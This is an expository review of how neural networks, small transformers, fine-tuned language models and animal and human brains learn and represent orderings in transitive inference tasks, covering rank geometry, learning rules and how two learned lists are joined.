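In the best solution, every gap is exactly 1. If one gap were wider, we could move all the items above it down a little and all the items below it up, balancing the two movements so that the average score stays the same. This would reduce the sum of the squares, because the items above have the higher average, so the solution couldn't have been the best one. For four items, the best scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and their squares add up to 5.

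### Why the ends stretch

Singh's trained networks, however, space the end items further apart than the middle ones. Singh attributes this to the number of constraints on each item. A middle item has two neighbours and so appears in two margin requirements, while an end item appears in only one. Singh concludes that an end item can therefore move outward with a smaller increase in the norm. On this view, the gaps would be equal only if every item had the same number of constraints, and the true minimum-norm solution has wider gaps at the ends.

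This can't be right, because the end items already had only one constraint each in the problem that Singh solved, and the proof never uses the number of constraints. An identity makes the point more directly. For N scores that average zero,

sum of squares = (1/N) × sum of (difference between two scores)² over all pairs.

If every gap is at least 1, two items d steps apart must differ by at least d. Only gaps of exactly 1 make all of these differences as small as possible at once. Moving an item outwards adds the most to the sum of squares when the item is at an end. Moving the top item from 1.5 to 1.6 adds 0.31, while moving the next item from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.11.

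The ends do stretch if the margin is a soft target that the network can miss at a price. Take four items and minimise

sum of (gap − 1)² + 0.1 × sum of squared ranks.

By symmetry the ranks are a, b, −b and −a. At the minimum, a tiny change in any rank leaves the total unchanged, which gives two equations:

1 − (a − b) = 0.1 × a

1 − 2b = 0.1 × (a + b)

The solution is a = 1.286 and b = 0.415, so the gaps are 0.871, 0.830 and 0.871.

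The left side of each equation is how far a gap falls short of 1, and the right side is a tenth of the sum of the ranks above that gap. The gaps act like springs that push the items apart, while the penalty pulls every item towards zero. The middle spring is squeezed more than the top one because it resists the pull on two items instead of one. "Stretching" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since all the gaps shrink and the outer ones shrink least. The whole list is 2.57 long, compared with 3 under hard margins.

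Singh's networks had a soft target of this kind. Their training combined weight decay with cross-entropy, a measure of error that keeps pushing two scores apart but pushes less as the gap grows. Any push that weakens like this makes the gaps smallest in the middle of the list. Counting constraints would also predict the wrong pattern of gaps for longer lists, because it distinguishes only the end items from the rest. Under a soft penalty, the gaps keep narrowing all the way to the centre.

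Memorised corrections have the same effect on the ranks as a soft penalty. In the formula for the ranks, α and p both act through λ, so a network with no penalty and α of about 0.048 has exactly the same four ranks as in the example above. A researcher therefore can't tell from the ranks alone whether the network fits its training pairs imperfectly or has memorised part of each answer. The researcher could find out by checking the scores for the taught pairs, since AB scores 0.871 in the network that fits imperfectly and exactly 1 in the one that has memorised part of each answer.

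### A rule for a single neuron

Least squares and weight penalties apply to the whole training set at once, which seems a lot to ask of a brain. Yang and Maass, in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, show that one neuron can learn a ranking by correcting itself one pair at a time. Each item is a pattern of input activity a, and the neuron's output, the weighted sum w·a, serves as the item's rank. When the neuron learns that item j ranks above item i, it applies the Rank Learning Rule:

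w ← w + η × e × (a_j − a_i).

The error signal e is 1 if j's output doesn't yet exceed i's by a margin δ, and 0 otherwise. Yang and Maass set δ to 1 and the learning rate η to 0.1. If the patterns are at right angles and have length one, each correction raises j's output by 0.1, lowers i's by 0.1 and leaves every other item's unchanged.

With ten items and training on neighbours only, the ranks first came out in the right order after an average of about 94 corrections. Learning was still fast when the patterns overlapped slightly, as they do in the human brain. The rule resembles gradient descent on the squared error, except that every correction is the same size, however large the error. It only requires the gap between two items to be large enough, so it can also learn from pairs that aren't neighbours. A regression that treats scores as distances would need as input that B and D are two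 steps apart, which a learner can't know until it has learned the order.

The Rank Convergence Theorem guarantees that the corrections eventually stop, whatever the items' order and whatever sequence the pairs appear in. Suppose the corrections never stopped, and consider only the items that keep being corrected. From some point on, the lowest of these items always loses, so its rank falls without limit. The next lowest rises only when it is too close to an item below it, so its rank must fall without limit too. The same argument applies to each item up the list, including the highest. But the highest always wins, so its rank must rise without limit, which is a contradiction.

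Averaged over 100 runs, the learned ranks had an S-shape, with wider gaps at the ends than in the middle. Yang and Maass attribute this to end items only ever moving outwards while corrections push the middle items up and down, as in the three sweeps above. This explanation applies to the ranks when the order first comes out right, which is when Yang and Maass measured them. If training on neighbours continues, the S should largely flatten, so a network can have stretched ends simply because its training stopped early. The S flattens because a correction to BC raises B and lowers C, which narrows the gaps on either side. A gap can therefore widen only through its own corrections, and these stop once it reaches the margin. With patterns of length one, every gap must finish between 1 and 1.2.

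### The distance and terminal-item effects

The symbolic distance effect follows from adding up gaps. The score for an untaught pair is the sum of all the gaps between the two items, so it grows with every step. The terminal-item effect follows from the outer gaps being wider. These are the scores for a seven-item list with α = 0.15 and no penalty:

| Steps apart | Pairs with an end item | Pairs without |
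|---|---|---|
| 1 (taught) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 | BD and DF 0.62, CE 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.82 | |
| 6 | 2.40 | |

The taught pairs are an exception to this pattern. Their memorised corrections raise their scores to 1, above the score of every untaught pair two steps apart, so accuracy should fall between one step and two before rising with distance. A penalty on the weights weakens this effect by making the score for a taught pair a blend of the memorised answer and the rank difference. The memorised answer's share of the blend is α/(α + p), which is half when α and p are both 0.15.

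This theory could describe both groups that Jensen and colleagues compared with betasort. The memorised share would be small for the macaques, who struggled with neighbouring pairs, and large for the students, who seemed to learn those pairs by rote. But if the theory can fit both patterns by adjusting α and p, neither pattern is a strong test of it.

Yang and Maass support their S-shape with data from monkeys and people who learned six pictures and did best on the neighbouring pairs at the two ends. But counting wins would give the same result, so pairs without end items are a better test. In a seven-item list, the theory predicts that CE is harder than BD or DF, although the items in each pair are two steps apart. In a six-item list, BD and CE are mirror images, so the theory predicts that they are equally hard. Degrande and colleagues' hens found CE harder, and if that difference is real,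 the theory doesn't explain it.

Cheng and Lippl looked for the same effects in language models. They continued training four small Llama and Qwen models on the neighbouring pairs of a nine-item order, using questions about whether one sports team would beat another. Some of the teams were invented. In most settings, the models then judged untaught pairs better than chance. When Cheng and Lippl trained either all of the weights or only the final layer, accuracy on the teams was higher for items further apart and for items near the ends. This agrees with the theory, though both effects can also occur without a partly conjunctive code.

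### Where the theory stops

Lippl and colleagues' theory treats all items as interchangeable, but a language model's items seldom are. The theory therefore can't predict two results that Cheng and Lippl got when they also trained their models on poker hands, ordered by which hand is more likely to win. When training adjusted all the weights, the models did better towards one end of the order instead of at both. Most also did worse when the real order was reversed, presumably because they had already learned something about poker.

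The formula for the ranks and Singh's proof identify the solution that a preference for small weights would select, but they don't describe how training proceeds. A network may take a long time to reach that solution, or may not stay there. Singh's networks developed an ordered line and then partly lost it as training continued.

A more serious gap is that the formula doesn't account for learned features. It assumes that the hidden units keep the same code throughout training, so that α is constant. This is a good approximation for very wide networks, and perhaps for language models that need only slight adjustment, but many networks change their hidden units substantially as they learn. Researchers call this the rich regime, and on many tasks it improves performance on new cases. In transitive inference, however, Lippl and colleagues found that such networks did poorly on untaught pairs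 and behaved in ways that the fixed networks did not. They too ended up with small weights, but the preference for small weights now applied to those leading into the hidden units, where the solution with the smallest weights was a local code that doesn't support transitive inference.

Singh's embeddings are also learned, and small weights do lead them to form a line, but Singh's model scores every pair by subtraction along one fixed direction, so it cannot memorise individual pairs. A preference for small weights therefore produces a ranking only when the network's representation allows a shared scale to be built with small weights. When training can change that representation, the solution with the smallest weights may not be a ranking.

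## Do trained networks place items along a line?

There are mathematical reasons to expect a ranking, but they rest on assumptions that may not hold in a real network. To check directly, researchers can train networks on the neighbouring pairs of one fixed order, test them on the other pairs, and examine how the successful networks represent the items.

Kay and colleagues studied this question in 2024 with networks far simpler than today's language models. Each of the seven items was a list of 100 random numbers, so the inputs contained no information about rank. The simplest networks received both items at once, one in a left slot and one in a right slot. The team trained 100 copies of logistic regression, which chooses using a single weighted sum of its inputs, and 100 multilayer perceptrons, which have hidden units. All 200 correctly judged every pair that had not appeared in training.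 In both types, an item's rank set the size of a unit's response and its slot set the sign, so adding the two responses amounted to subtracting one rank from the other.

This is unsurprising for logistic regression, because a single weighted sum has no term for a particular pair and so cannot memorise one. The perceptrons could have memorised their pairs, so their perfect results are better evidence that ordinary training favours ranks.

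Kay and colleagues then made the task harder by presenting the items one after the other, with a blank delay in between. Answering "first" or "second" now required working memory, which a recurrent network can provide by keeping its units active through the delay. The team trained 200 recurrent networks in each of ten settings, varying the initial strength of the recurrent connections, the penalty on large weights and high activity, and whether training could change the input connections as well as the recurrent ones. All 2,000 networks learned the taught pairs. The last two columns show how many of each 200 networks also judged every untaught pair correctly.

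| Initial recurrent strength | Penalty | Input and recurrent connections trainable | Only recurrent connections trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 200 | 181 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 198 | 165 |
| 2 | none | 192 | 110 |
| 4 | none | 162 | 65 |

Where only the recurrent connections could change, both weak initial connections and penalties helped. Cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.01 reduced the number of successful networks by 19, and doubling the initial strength from 0.5 to 1 reduced it by another 16. The last two rows differ in several settings at once, so the effects of penalty and initial strength can't be separated there. Strong random connections may hurt by mixing the two items together, which would give every pair its own pattern of activity. In Cheng and Lippl's terms, the conjunctivity factor would then be close to 1, and slight irregularities in the code could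 reverse the tiny differences in rank.

### Subtraction across a delay

A recurrent network that receives the two items one at a time takes both in through the same input connections, so those connections can't give them opposite signs. The tightly constrained networks with trainable inputs learned another way to subtract.

Suppose the items A to G have positions from 3 down to −3 along a line in the network's activity. When B comes first, the input connections move the activity to 2. During the delay, the activity rotates by about half a turn, in a plane that contains the line, to −2. If D comes second, the input connections add its position, 0, so the activity stays at −2. The output connections produce the answer "first" from a negative value. If D comes first and B second, the activity starts at 0, stays there through the rotation, and moves to 2 when B arrives, so the answer is "second".

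The final position is therefore

r(second item) − r(first item),

although the network only ever adds its inputs. The half-turn supplies the minus sign. Items further apart in rank leave the activity further from zero, so the network responds sooner, as in the symbolic distance effect.

Kay and colleagues tested whether the rotation could do this on its own. Near the state where trials begin, they found a fixed point, where the network's activity would stay constant. They approximated the network's behaviour around that point with linear equations and kept only the two-dimensional plane of the rotation. When they fed the usual items into this reduced system, a straight line still separated the trials that called for "first" from those that called for "second". The rotation is therefore sufficient for the task. But they simulated only this part of the network, and did not disable the rotation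 in the full network to see whether its answers failed.

Other studies have found similar solutions. Raglio (2025), in *From sequence processing to abstract cognition*, solved the task with a simple linear model inside a recurrent network, and reports that the geometry this model predicts also appears in the premotor cortex of two macaques. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes a subtraction in networks whose connections keep changing during the task, though these networks were trained on all the pairs.

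### What people's response times rule out

Presenting the items one after the other also revealed an effect that earlier experiments could not detect. When a pair includes A or G, the response time can depend on whether that end item comes first or second.

Subtraction explains why. With a perfect half-turn, A and D leave the activity three units from zero in either order. In the tightly constrained networks, however, an end item's position moves toward zero during the delay. If it moves a fifth of the way, A followed by D leaves the activity at −2.4, while D followed by A leaves it at 3, so the network responds faster when A comes second. In most of the other networks, the delay amplifies the first item, and responses are faster when the end item comes first.

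Kay and colleagues gave the same task to 392 people online, with seven fractal images and a one-second delay. They analysed the 292 who scored above 50% on the taught pairs by the end of training. These people chose correctly 60% of the time when they first saw pairs that had no end item. The 65 who had learned the taught pairs best were correct 75% of the time.

Of the 292 people, 189 responded faster on average when the end item came first, and 103 when it came second. The difference was statistically significant for 48% of the first group and 6% of the second. Most people therefore behaved unlike the tightly constrained networks, which consistently responded faster when the end item came second. Networks with trainable inputs and intermediate constraints gave the best quantitative match to the human responses.

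This counts against those networks as models of people, but less strongly against subtraction. If the delay stretched the first item's position by a fifth instead of shrinking it, A followed by D would leave the activity at −3.6, and D followed by A would still leave it at 3. Such a network would also subtract, and it would show the human pattern. The response times therefore count against the idea that the first item's position shrinks during the delay.

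### A transformer's line that comes and goes

In Kay and colleagues' networks, the items were fixed vectors, but training can directly change a transformer's embeddings. Singh trained very small transformers, with one layer and about 50,000 parameters, on pairs of neighbouring items from lists of 10, 15 or 20 items.

With 15 items there were only 28 training questions (14 neighbouring pairs, each in both orders), and the network answered them correctly almost at once, but it initially did badly on distant pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rose later, together with the share of the embeddings' variation that lay along their first principal component. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. At the peak, the items' positions along that component had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranks, up from essentially zero at the start of training.

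Singh also found a distance effect in networks that had stopped making mistakes. For each pair, Singh subtracted the network's score for the wrong answer from its score for the correct one. This margin grew with the distance between the items in the ordering, as did the gap between their positions on the line. Singh could therefore detect the effect from output scores, without the added noise that Kay and colleagues needed.

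As training continued, the line degraded and accuracy on distant pairs fell, even though the weight decay that supposedly selects the line was still operating. Singh's proof doesn't cover the path that training takes. The full network may also reach solutions with a lower weight penalty than the proof allows, since its attention and other layers can do more than subtract along one direction.

Singh rightly calls these results correlational. Some other change, such as a general shrinking of the weights, could produce both the line and the accuracy, and Singh did not move any items along the line to see whether the answers changed. The measurements were also taken when accuracy on distant pairs was highest, with weight decay tuned separately for each list length, so they show a successful network at its best. The same network could be much less ordered earlier or later in training.

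### A line of pairs

A second transformer experiment found an ordered line at a different stage of the calculation. In the in-weights version of the task in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, a two-layer transformer trained on seven images judged untaught pairs better than chance at every distance. It was more accurate when the items were further apart, and more accurate still when the pair included an end item. Unlike the partly memorising networks in Lippl and colleagues' theory, it was not clearly more accurate on the pairs it had been trained on.

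The team applied principal component analysis to the responses of the network's final layer to every possible pair. The first component accounted for about 41% of the variation, and the pairs fell along it in order of signed distance. AG and GA, whose items are six steps apart in opposite directions, lay at the two ends, and pairs of neighbouring items lay in the middle. The second component accounted for about 11% and seemed to reflect which item came second.

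Each point on this line is a pair, so the line shows the results of comparisons, not the positions of the items. Some separation was inevitable, because training required an output of +1 for pairs in the right order and −1 for the rest. The gradation is more informative, since AG ended up further out than AB and BC even though training gave AB and BC the same target and did not require a larger response to AG. Differences in rank would produce exactly this arrangement. But the ranks are still an inference, and nearly half of the variation lies outside these two components. The team disabled attention heads only in models that learned the order from the prompt, so the evidence from models that learned it in their weights is also correlational.

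The two transformer experiments gave conflicting results about weight decay. Singh reports that networks without it never organised their items, but the seven-image network did so with a weight decay of only 0.0000001. The difference in their inputs might matter. The seven-image network received fixed descriptions of the two images side by side, which already code the items separately, whereas Singh's network had to build its code from random embeddings.

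### Learning who is next to whom

A network can also arrange items without comparing them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links. Given one node, the network had to name a node linked to it. Unlike the relation "A is above B", the links had no direction.

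The main graph has a central node with many separate branches of equal length. The network learned the links between nodes and also a harder task, which was to take the node at the tip of a branch and name the node next to the centre on the same branch. Training included this task for 75% of the branches, and the test used the rest.

Chaining would mean working back from the tip one link at a time, up to ten times, without writing out the intermediate steps. It should also be very hard to learn, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the length of the branch and training gives no credit for a partly correct chain. Even so, transformers and Mamba, a rival type of network, succeeded on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy on the unseen branches.

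The embeddings suggest how the network did this. Nodes on the same branch had moved close together, so the network could pick the starting node whose embedding best matched the tip's, using one comparison instead of following the whole chain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory, in contrast to associative memory, which looks up each link as a separate pair. The clusters appeared even when the network learned only the links and not the harder question.

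In one experiment, networks with embeddings frozen at their random starting values could still memorise the links of small graphs, but they failed to learn to answer the harder question. Freezing prevented the geometry from forming, so this is some causal evidence that the ability depends on it. But freezing also prevented the embeddings from learning anything else, so editing the positions in a trained network would be a more precise test.

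The usual explanations for such a geometry don't seem to work, which is the puzzle in the paper's title. Lookup was easier to learn. On a small graph, it formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry also formed in wide networks without weight decay. On graphs of this kind, lookup needs at most twice as much storage or squared weight as geometry, and in some designs it needs no more. A preference for small weights is therefore a weaker explanation here than it is for comparisons, where Cheng and Lippl's penalties always favour some ranking.

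Noroozizadeh and colleagues find part of the answer in a simpler two-layer network that can't use lookup. This network tends to learn the patterns that change least between neighboring nodes of a graph. It is still not known why deeper networks do something similar when they can use lookup.

If the nodes are seven items in a row, the smoothest pattern that isn't constant gives item k the position cos(π(k − ½)/7). From A to G, the positions are 0.97, 0.78, 0.43, 0, −0.43, −0.78 and −0.97. So a network that learned only which items are neighbours could still place them in order along a line, but its training wouldn't determine which end is the top. The gaps between neighbours would be 0.19 at the ends and 0.43 in the middle, whereas networks trained on comparisons tend to have their widest gaps at the ends. In principle, the spacing could help show which kind of training produced a line.

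Such an order can also be hard to see in a plot. In some of these networks, linked nodes lay far apart and nodes two links apart lay close together, so the embeddings zigzagged. The zigzag helps stop the network from predicting that a node is its own neighbour, and it usually disappeared when the team added links from each node to itself. A suitable probe can still recover the overall arrangement from these embeddings.

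### New words in trained language models

All of these networks began with random weights. A pretrained language model offers a different test, because it may already have a scale on which new items can be placed. In *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added ten new words to two Llama models and a Mistral model, and trained only the embeddings of those words. The training questions asked, in various phrasings, whether one new word was smaller than another.

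At first, the training set contained only true statements about neighbours. Llama-3-8B scored between 97% and 99% on pairs it hadn't been trained on, at every distance, but only 1% on neighbouring pairs in reverse order. It had mostly learned to agree with any statement that one new word was smaller than another. The earlier experiments avoided this by training on each pair in both orders, with opposite answers.

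Shaki and colleagues therefore added false statements to the training set: the neighbouring pairs in reverse, and each word compared with itself. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on untaught pairs then rose with distance, though not at every step:

| Steps apart | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 55% | 61% | 65% | 65% | 76% | 90% | 90% |

Mistral's accuracy rose from 56% for words two steps apart to 94% for words nine steps apart. Chaining predicts that accuracy falls with distance, so this result favours comparison on a scale. However, some of the rise may be a terminal-item effect, because every pair eight or nine steps apart includes the first or last word.

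When the team averaged each word's embedding over ten training runs, the embeddings formed a curve in the right order, much like the curve formed by Llama's own embeddings of the numbers 0 to 99. No single run showed this pattern. Each run started from different random embeddings with thousands of dimensions, and much of that randomness probably survived training. Averaging would shrink it and preserve whatever the runs had in common. The runs could share a direction because the rest of the model was identical each time.

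The averaged embeddings also worked almost as well as the separate ones. Accuracy rose by one percentage point for Llama-3-8B and fell by two for Mistral and six for the smaller Llama. This suggests that the answers depend largely on what the runs share. The team didn't move words along the curve, so it's unclear whether the answers depend on the curve in particular. Shaki and colleagues suspect that the models treat the new words much as they treat numbers, which fits the results but still needs that test.

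### Correct rankings without a straight line

A network can rank every item correctly without placing the items on a line. Kay and colleagues scored how close the responses to the seven items came to a straight line, on a scale from 0 to 1, where random points score about 0.28. These are the averages for recurrent networks that judged every untaught pair correctly:

| Trainable connections | Constraints | Start of delay | End of delay |
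|---|---|---|---|
| Input and recurrent | Tightest | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Input and recurrent | Loosest | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Recurrent only | Tightest | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Recurrent only | Loosest | 0.29 | 0.39 |

When training can't change the input connections, the items start out scattered at random. During the delay, the recurrent connections then move them towards a line under tight constraints, but barely move them under loose ones. Some networks end up with the items in a V shape.

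These networks can still compare ranks. The output depends only on the activity along one direction, so the answers will be right if the items are in order along that direction, however they bend or scatter in the others. A straight line requires both this ordering and very little variation in the other directions. In a network that adds up one contribution from each item, correct answers on every pair more or less guarantee the ordering. Whether the other variation disappears depends on training. A penalty on size tends to remove it, as in the first step of Singh's proof, and this helps explain why lines are common.

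Trained networks don't always place items in order along a line. Of Kay and colleagues' 2,000 recurrent networks, 327 learned every taught pair but got at least one untaught pair wrong. The rich-regime networks of Lippl and colleagues, which learn their own features, are another exception. Russin and colleagues show that networks can also reach the right answer by chaining premises.

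## How do brains encode rank and join two learned orders?

Researchers can't inspect a brain's ranking as directly as an artificial network's, because electrodes record only a small sample of neurons and scanners average over many thousands. Still, recordings suggest that brains give items positions on a scale. Yang and Maass describe two codes for rank in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*. In a summation code, a neuron's firing rate rises or falls steadily from one end of the order to the other. In a heterogeneous code, each neuron fires most for one rank, such as third, and less for the ranks on either side.

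A summation code makes rank comparison easy, because another brain area only has to compare two firing rates. Much of the evidence comes from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the monkey brain. Activity there varies mainly along one dimension, and many neurons code numbers and other magnitudes in a similar way.

There is less evidence for learned rank in particular. In the recordings closest to Yang and Maass's own task, two items always appeared together, and the firing of LIP neurons reflected the sum of their ranks. This sum doesn't show which item ranks higher. If A to G have ranks 7 to 1, the ranks of B and D add up to 10 whichever side each item is on, as do those of A and E. Yang and Maass predict that LIP neurons will also signal the rank of an item shown alone, but they leave this for future experiments to test.

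Frontal areas also seem to be involved. The macaque premotor recordings matched Raglio's model, and Yang and Maass suggest that rank estimates may also emerge in the prefrontal cortex.

### Brain activity and a person's own ranking

Liu and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 27 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields the brain produces outside the head. Nearly all of them had settled on rankings that were wrong but self-consistent, so the team could test whether the participants' brain activity reflected the true order or their own.

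Before learning the ranking, participants saw the eight pictures one after another and judged whether each object was larger in real life than the one before. After learning, they again compared each picture with the one before, but by the new ranking. For every pair of pictures, Liu and colleagues measured how much the two patterns of brain activity differed. They then tested how well the pictures' appearance, the objects' real sizes and the participant's own ranking accounted for these differences.

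Differences in appearance showed up 165 to 290 milliseconds after a picture came on, and differences in real size at 240 to 480 milliseconds. Each participant's own ranking appeared only at 685 to 775 milliseconds, most clearly at sensors over the middle of the parietal cortex. When the team swapped rankings between participants, the rankings matched the sensor recordings less well (p = 0.01).

However, the result is fragile. The effect of ranking was just significant (p = 0.041) after the researchers subtracted the same measure taken before learning. It was not significant without that subtraction (p = 0.13) or when they included three people they had excluded for below-chance performance (p = 0.089). Items close in rank could also produce similar activity because they lead to similar answers. An item near the top of someone's ranking gets the answer "higher" on most trials, and the person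 may have decided on an answer by 700 milliseconds. Even if the activity does reflect rank, the result does not distinguish a summation code from a heterogeneous code, because both would make neighbouring items look alike.

### Damage to the hippocampus

Damaging a brain area can show whether it is necessary, which recordings cannot do. In 1997 Dusek and Eichenbaum tested rats on a five-item list of odours. In some rats they had cut the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to deeper parts of the brain. In others they had removed the perirhinal and entorhinal cortex, through which the hippocampus exchanges signals with the rest of the cortex. Both groups learned the four premise pairs about as well as healthy rats and chose A over E. But unlike healthy rats, they failed to choose B over D.

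The rats seem to have lost the order but kept the stored pairs. Their success with A and E fits this, since counting wins is enough for that pair. But the surgery disconnected the hippocampus rather than removing it alone, and may have affected more than the hippocampus. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* (2024) notes that selective damage to the hippocampus or the lateral prefrontal cortex does not necessarily impair this kind of judgement in people or animals.

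The hippocampus may help build an order from trial and error while other areas store it, which would reconcile these results. The same paper describes an experiment in which mice learned that X predicts Y and that Y predicts Z. While the mice rested, their hippocampal neurons fired together in a way that linked X directly to Z. Another team found that hippocampal activity in people grew during learning from rewards but did not correlate with success on untaught pairs. The parietal study found no hippocampal activity related to inference, perhaps because its participants built the order deliberately in working memory.

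### Why the line looks bent

In two-dimensional plots, the brain's responses to a list form a horseshoe, both in human brain scans and in recordings from macaque LIP. They would form a straight line if every neuron used a summation code. Yang and Maass attribute the bend to neurons that respond most strongly to particular ranks.

In this example, eight neurons represent six items, and each neuron either fires (1) or stays silent (0). Each item activates three neurons and shares two of them with each neighbour. The last two columns give each item's position in a principal component plot.

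| Item | Neurons that fire | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 1.11 | 0 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| E | 5, 6, 7 | −1.11 | 0 |
| F | 6, 7, 8 | −1.11 | 0.87 |

The points run down one side of a U, along the bottom and up the other side. They can't lie on a straight line because the distances between them stop growing. A differs from B in two neurons, from C in four, and from D, E and F in six each. On a straight line, F would have to be further from A than D is.

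Yang and Maass prove a more general version for long lists. If neurons' preferred ranks overlap, the covariance between two neurons depends mainly on how far apart those ranks are, at least away from the ends of the list. The main components of such a code are waves. Let θ run from 0° at one end of the list to 180° at the other. The first component is then close to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ. Since

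cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1,

the second coordinate is roughly twice the square of the first, minus one, which is a parabola. Without overlap the argument fails, because every item is then equally far from every other and the code contains no order for the plot to show.

Rank can be easy to read from a code even when its plot is bent. In the example, if neuron 1 has a weight of 1, neuron 2 a weight of 2, and so on, the weighted sums for A to F are 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, which are evenly spaced. The code therefore has an exact rank direction, but it differs from the direction of greatest variation (the first component), on which A and B tie. Adding neurons with a summation code would separate A and B along the first component but leave the bend in place.

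The same brain could easily have both codes. In Yang and Maass's model, the neurons that prefer particular ranks get their input from neurons that use the summation code. The rank-preferring neurons have different thresholds, so each starts to fire at a different rank, and inhibition silences it at higher ranks.

This shows that overlapping preferences are enough to produce a horseshoe, but other things could produce one too. For example, items in the middle of a list are harder to judge, so any activity that rises with difficulty would push them to one side of the line. A horseshoe alone therefore isn't good evidence for neurons that prefer particular ranks. Researchers can look for such neurons directly with electrode recordings.

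### One new fact, ten changed answers

Changing a learned order is a stronger test of how the learner stores it. Suppose a learner knows two separate lists, A to D and E to H, and has given both lists the same evenly spaced ranks. It then learns that D is above E, which implies that every item in the first list is above every item in the second.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
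| Before | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Only D and E move | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both lists move | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

There are 16 pairs with one item from each list. Before the learner sees the new fact, comparing ranks gives the right answer for six of them, the wrong answer for six and a tie for four. Joining the lists should therefore change ten answers, nine of them about pairs the learner was never taught.

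A learner that looked up each pair separately would change only its answer for D and E. One that chained pairs together would get all 16 pairs right as soon as it had stored the new link, though it would make more errors or answer more slowly for distant items. Joining the lists is harder for a learner that uses ranks, because it also has to move items that aren't on screen. If it moved only D and E, D would pass C and E would fall below F, which contradicts what the learner already knew.

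### Joining lists in people

Yang and Maass tested their model on an experiment in which 34 people learned about 12 unfamiliar objects, ranked by a made-up quality called "brispiness". The objects formed two lists of six, and people learned only neighbouring pairs within each list. They then saw the objects one at a time and judged, without feedback, whether each was more or less brispy than the one before. During this task, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

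Within each list, participants were right on 86% of the taught pairs and 97% of the untaught ones, and they answered about 72 milliseconds faster for each extra step between the objects. They also compared objects across lists without being told how. They tended to judge the second object of one list more brispy than the fourth of the other, and they were slowest when two objects held the same place in their lists.

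The scans fit this behaviour. The posterior parietal cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, at the top of the frontal lobe, represented the two lists along overlapping curves. A classifier trained to tell ranks apart in one list also worked better than chance on the other, whose objects looked quite different. It did not do so reliably with data from a visual area.

People then spent about two minutes on 20 trials with a single new pair, learning that the bottom object of the first list was more brispy than the top object of the second. When tested again on all the objects, people on average treated them as one list of 12. Answers were now 29 milliseconds faster per step across the whole range, which is evidence against chaining.

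Not everyone joined the lists, and median accuracy fell from 88% to 80%. The less accurate half mostly answered as if the two lists were still separate. They had learned the new fact, since 86% of their answers about the linking pair agreed with it, up from 6% before, but they had stored it as an exception, much as in lookup.

In the scans, the two overlapping curves had become one long curve. The researchers found no evidence that the brain instead kept both curves and added a separate signal for which list an object came from. People whose parietal activity had shifted further towards a single-list pattern also answered more as if there were one list (r = 0.49), and the correlation in the prefrontal area was 0.40. These correlations leave much of the difference between people unexplained, and they don't show that the change in activity caused the change in answers.

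The experimenters trained an artificial network with one hidden layer on the same task. It placed both lists on overlapping lines and scored 98% on untaught pairs within each list. But ordinary gradient descent could not join the lists. Even after long training on the linking pair, the network learned that pair as an exception, as the less successful people did.

To fix this, the experimenters added a table of the network's certainty about the relation between each pair of objects. A correction to one object then moved the others too, and moved them further when their relation to that object was more certain. When certainty grew at a moderate rate, 20 trials pushed the two lists apart, each as a whole. If it grew too slowly, the linking pair remained an exception, and if it grew too fast, the linked objects separated from their lists.

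Yang and Maass found a simpler method. Their neuron computes a rank by adding an input for the item to an input for the list it belongs to. When the linking pair is presented, the Rank Learning Rule adjusts the item's weights, and a similar rule adjusts the list's weights eight times as fast. If both inputs are equally strong, every other item in the list moves eight units for every nine that the linked item moves, so the order within the list stays the same. Two presentations of the linking pair were enough to put all 12 items in order.

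That speed depends on the experimenter labeling each item with the list it belongs to. The model can move a whole list at once only because all its items share a label. People in the brispiness experiment might have had a similar cue, since they learned the lists in separate blocks of trials. The method doesn't explain how a learner would discover which items belong together.

### Revising items that are not on screen

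The network in Miconi and Kay's *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* learns this from experience. It has 200 recurrent units and two kinds of weights, fixed and plastic. Gradient descent sets the fixed weights over many thousands of practice lists, each with new random items. While the network learns a list, only the plastic weights change. They follow a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to the activity of the two units it connects, and a signal produced by the network sets the size and direction of each change.

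Miconi and Kay wiped the network's activity after every trial, so it could remember earlier trials only through its plastic weights. Each trial has four steps. Suppose D and E appear together for the first time, after the network has already learned CD and EF:

1. The input weights for the two items are nearly opposite, so the network's activity starts as the difference between D and E.
2. The plastic weights convert this difference into a position along the decision axis, which gives the answer. At the same time, the network reactivates traces of D and E, and also of C and F, which it has seen beside them.
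3. Feedback arrives. The network couples D with E, so that either will bring back the other in future, and activates a trace of the decision axis.
4. A stronger learning signal, which depends on whether the answer was right, ties the reactivated items to the decision axis. C and D move one way along it, and E and F move the other way.

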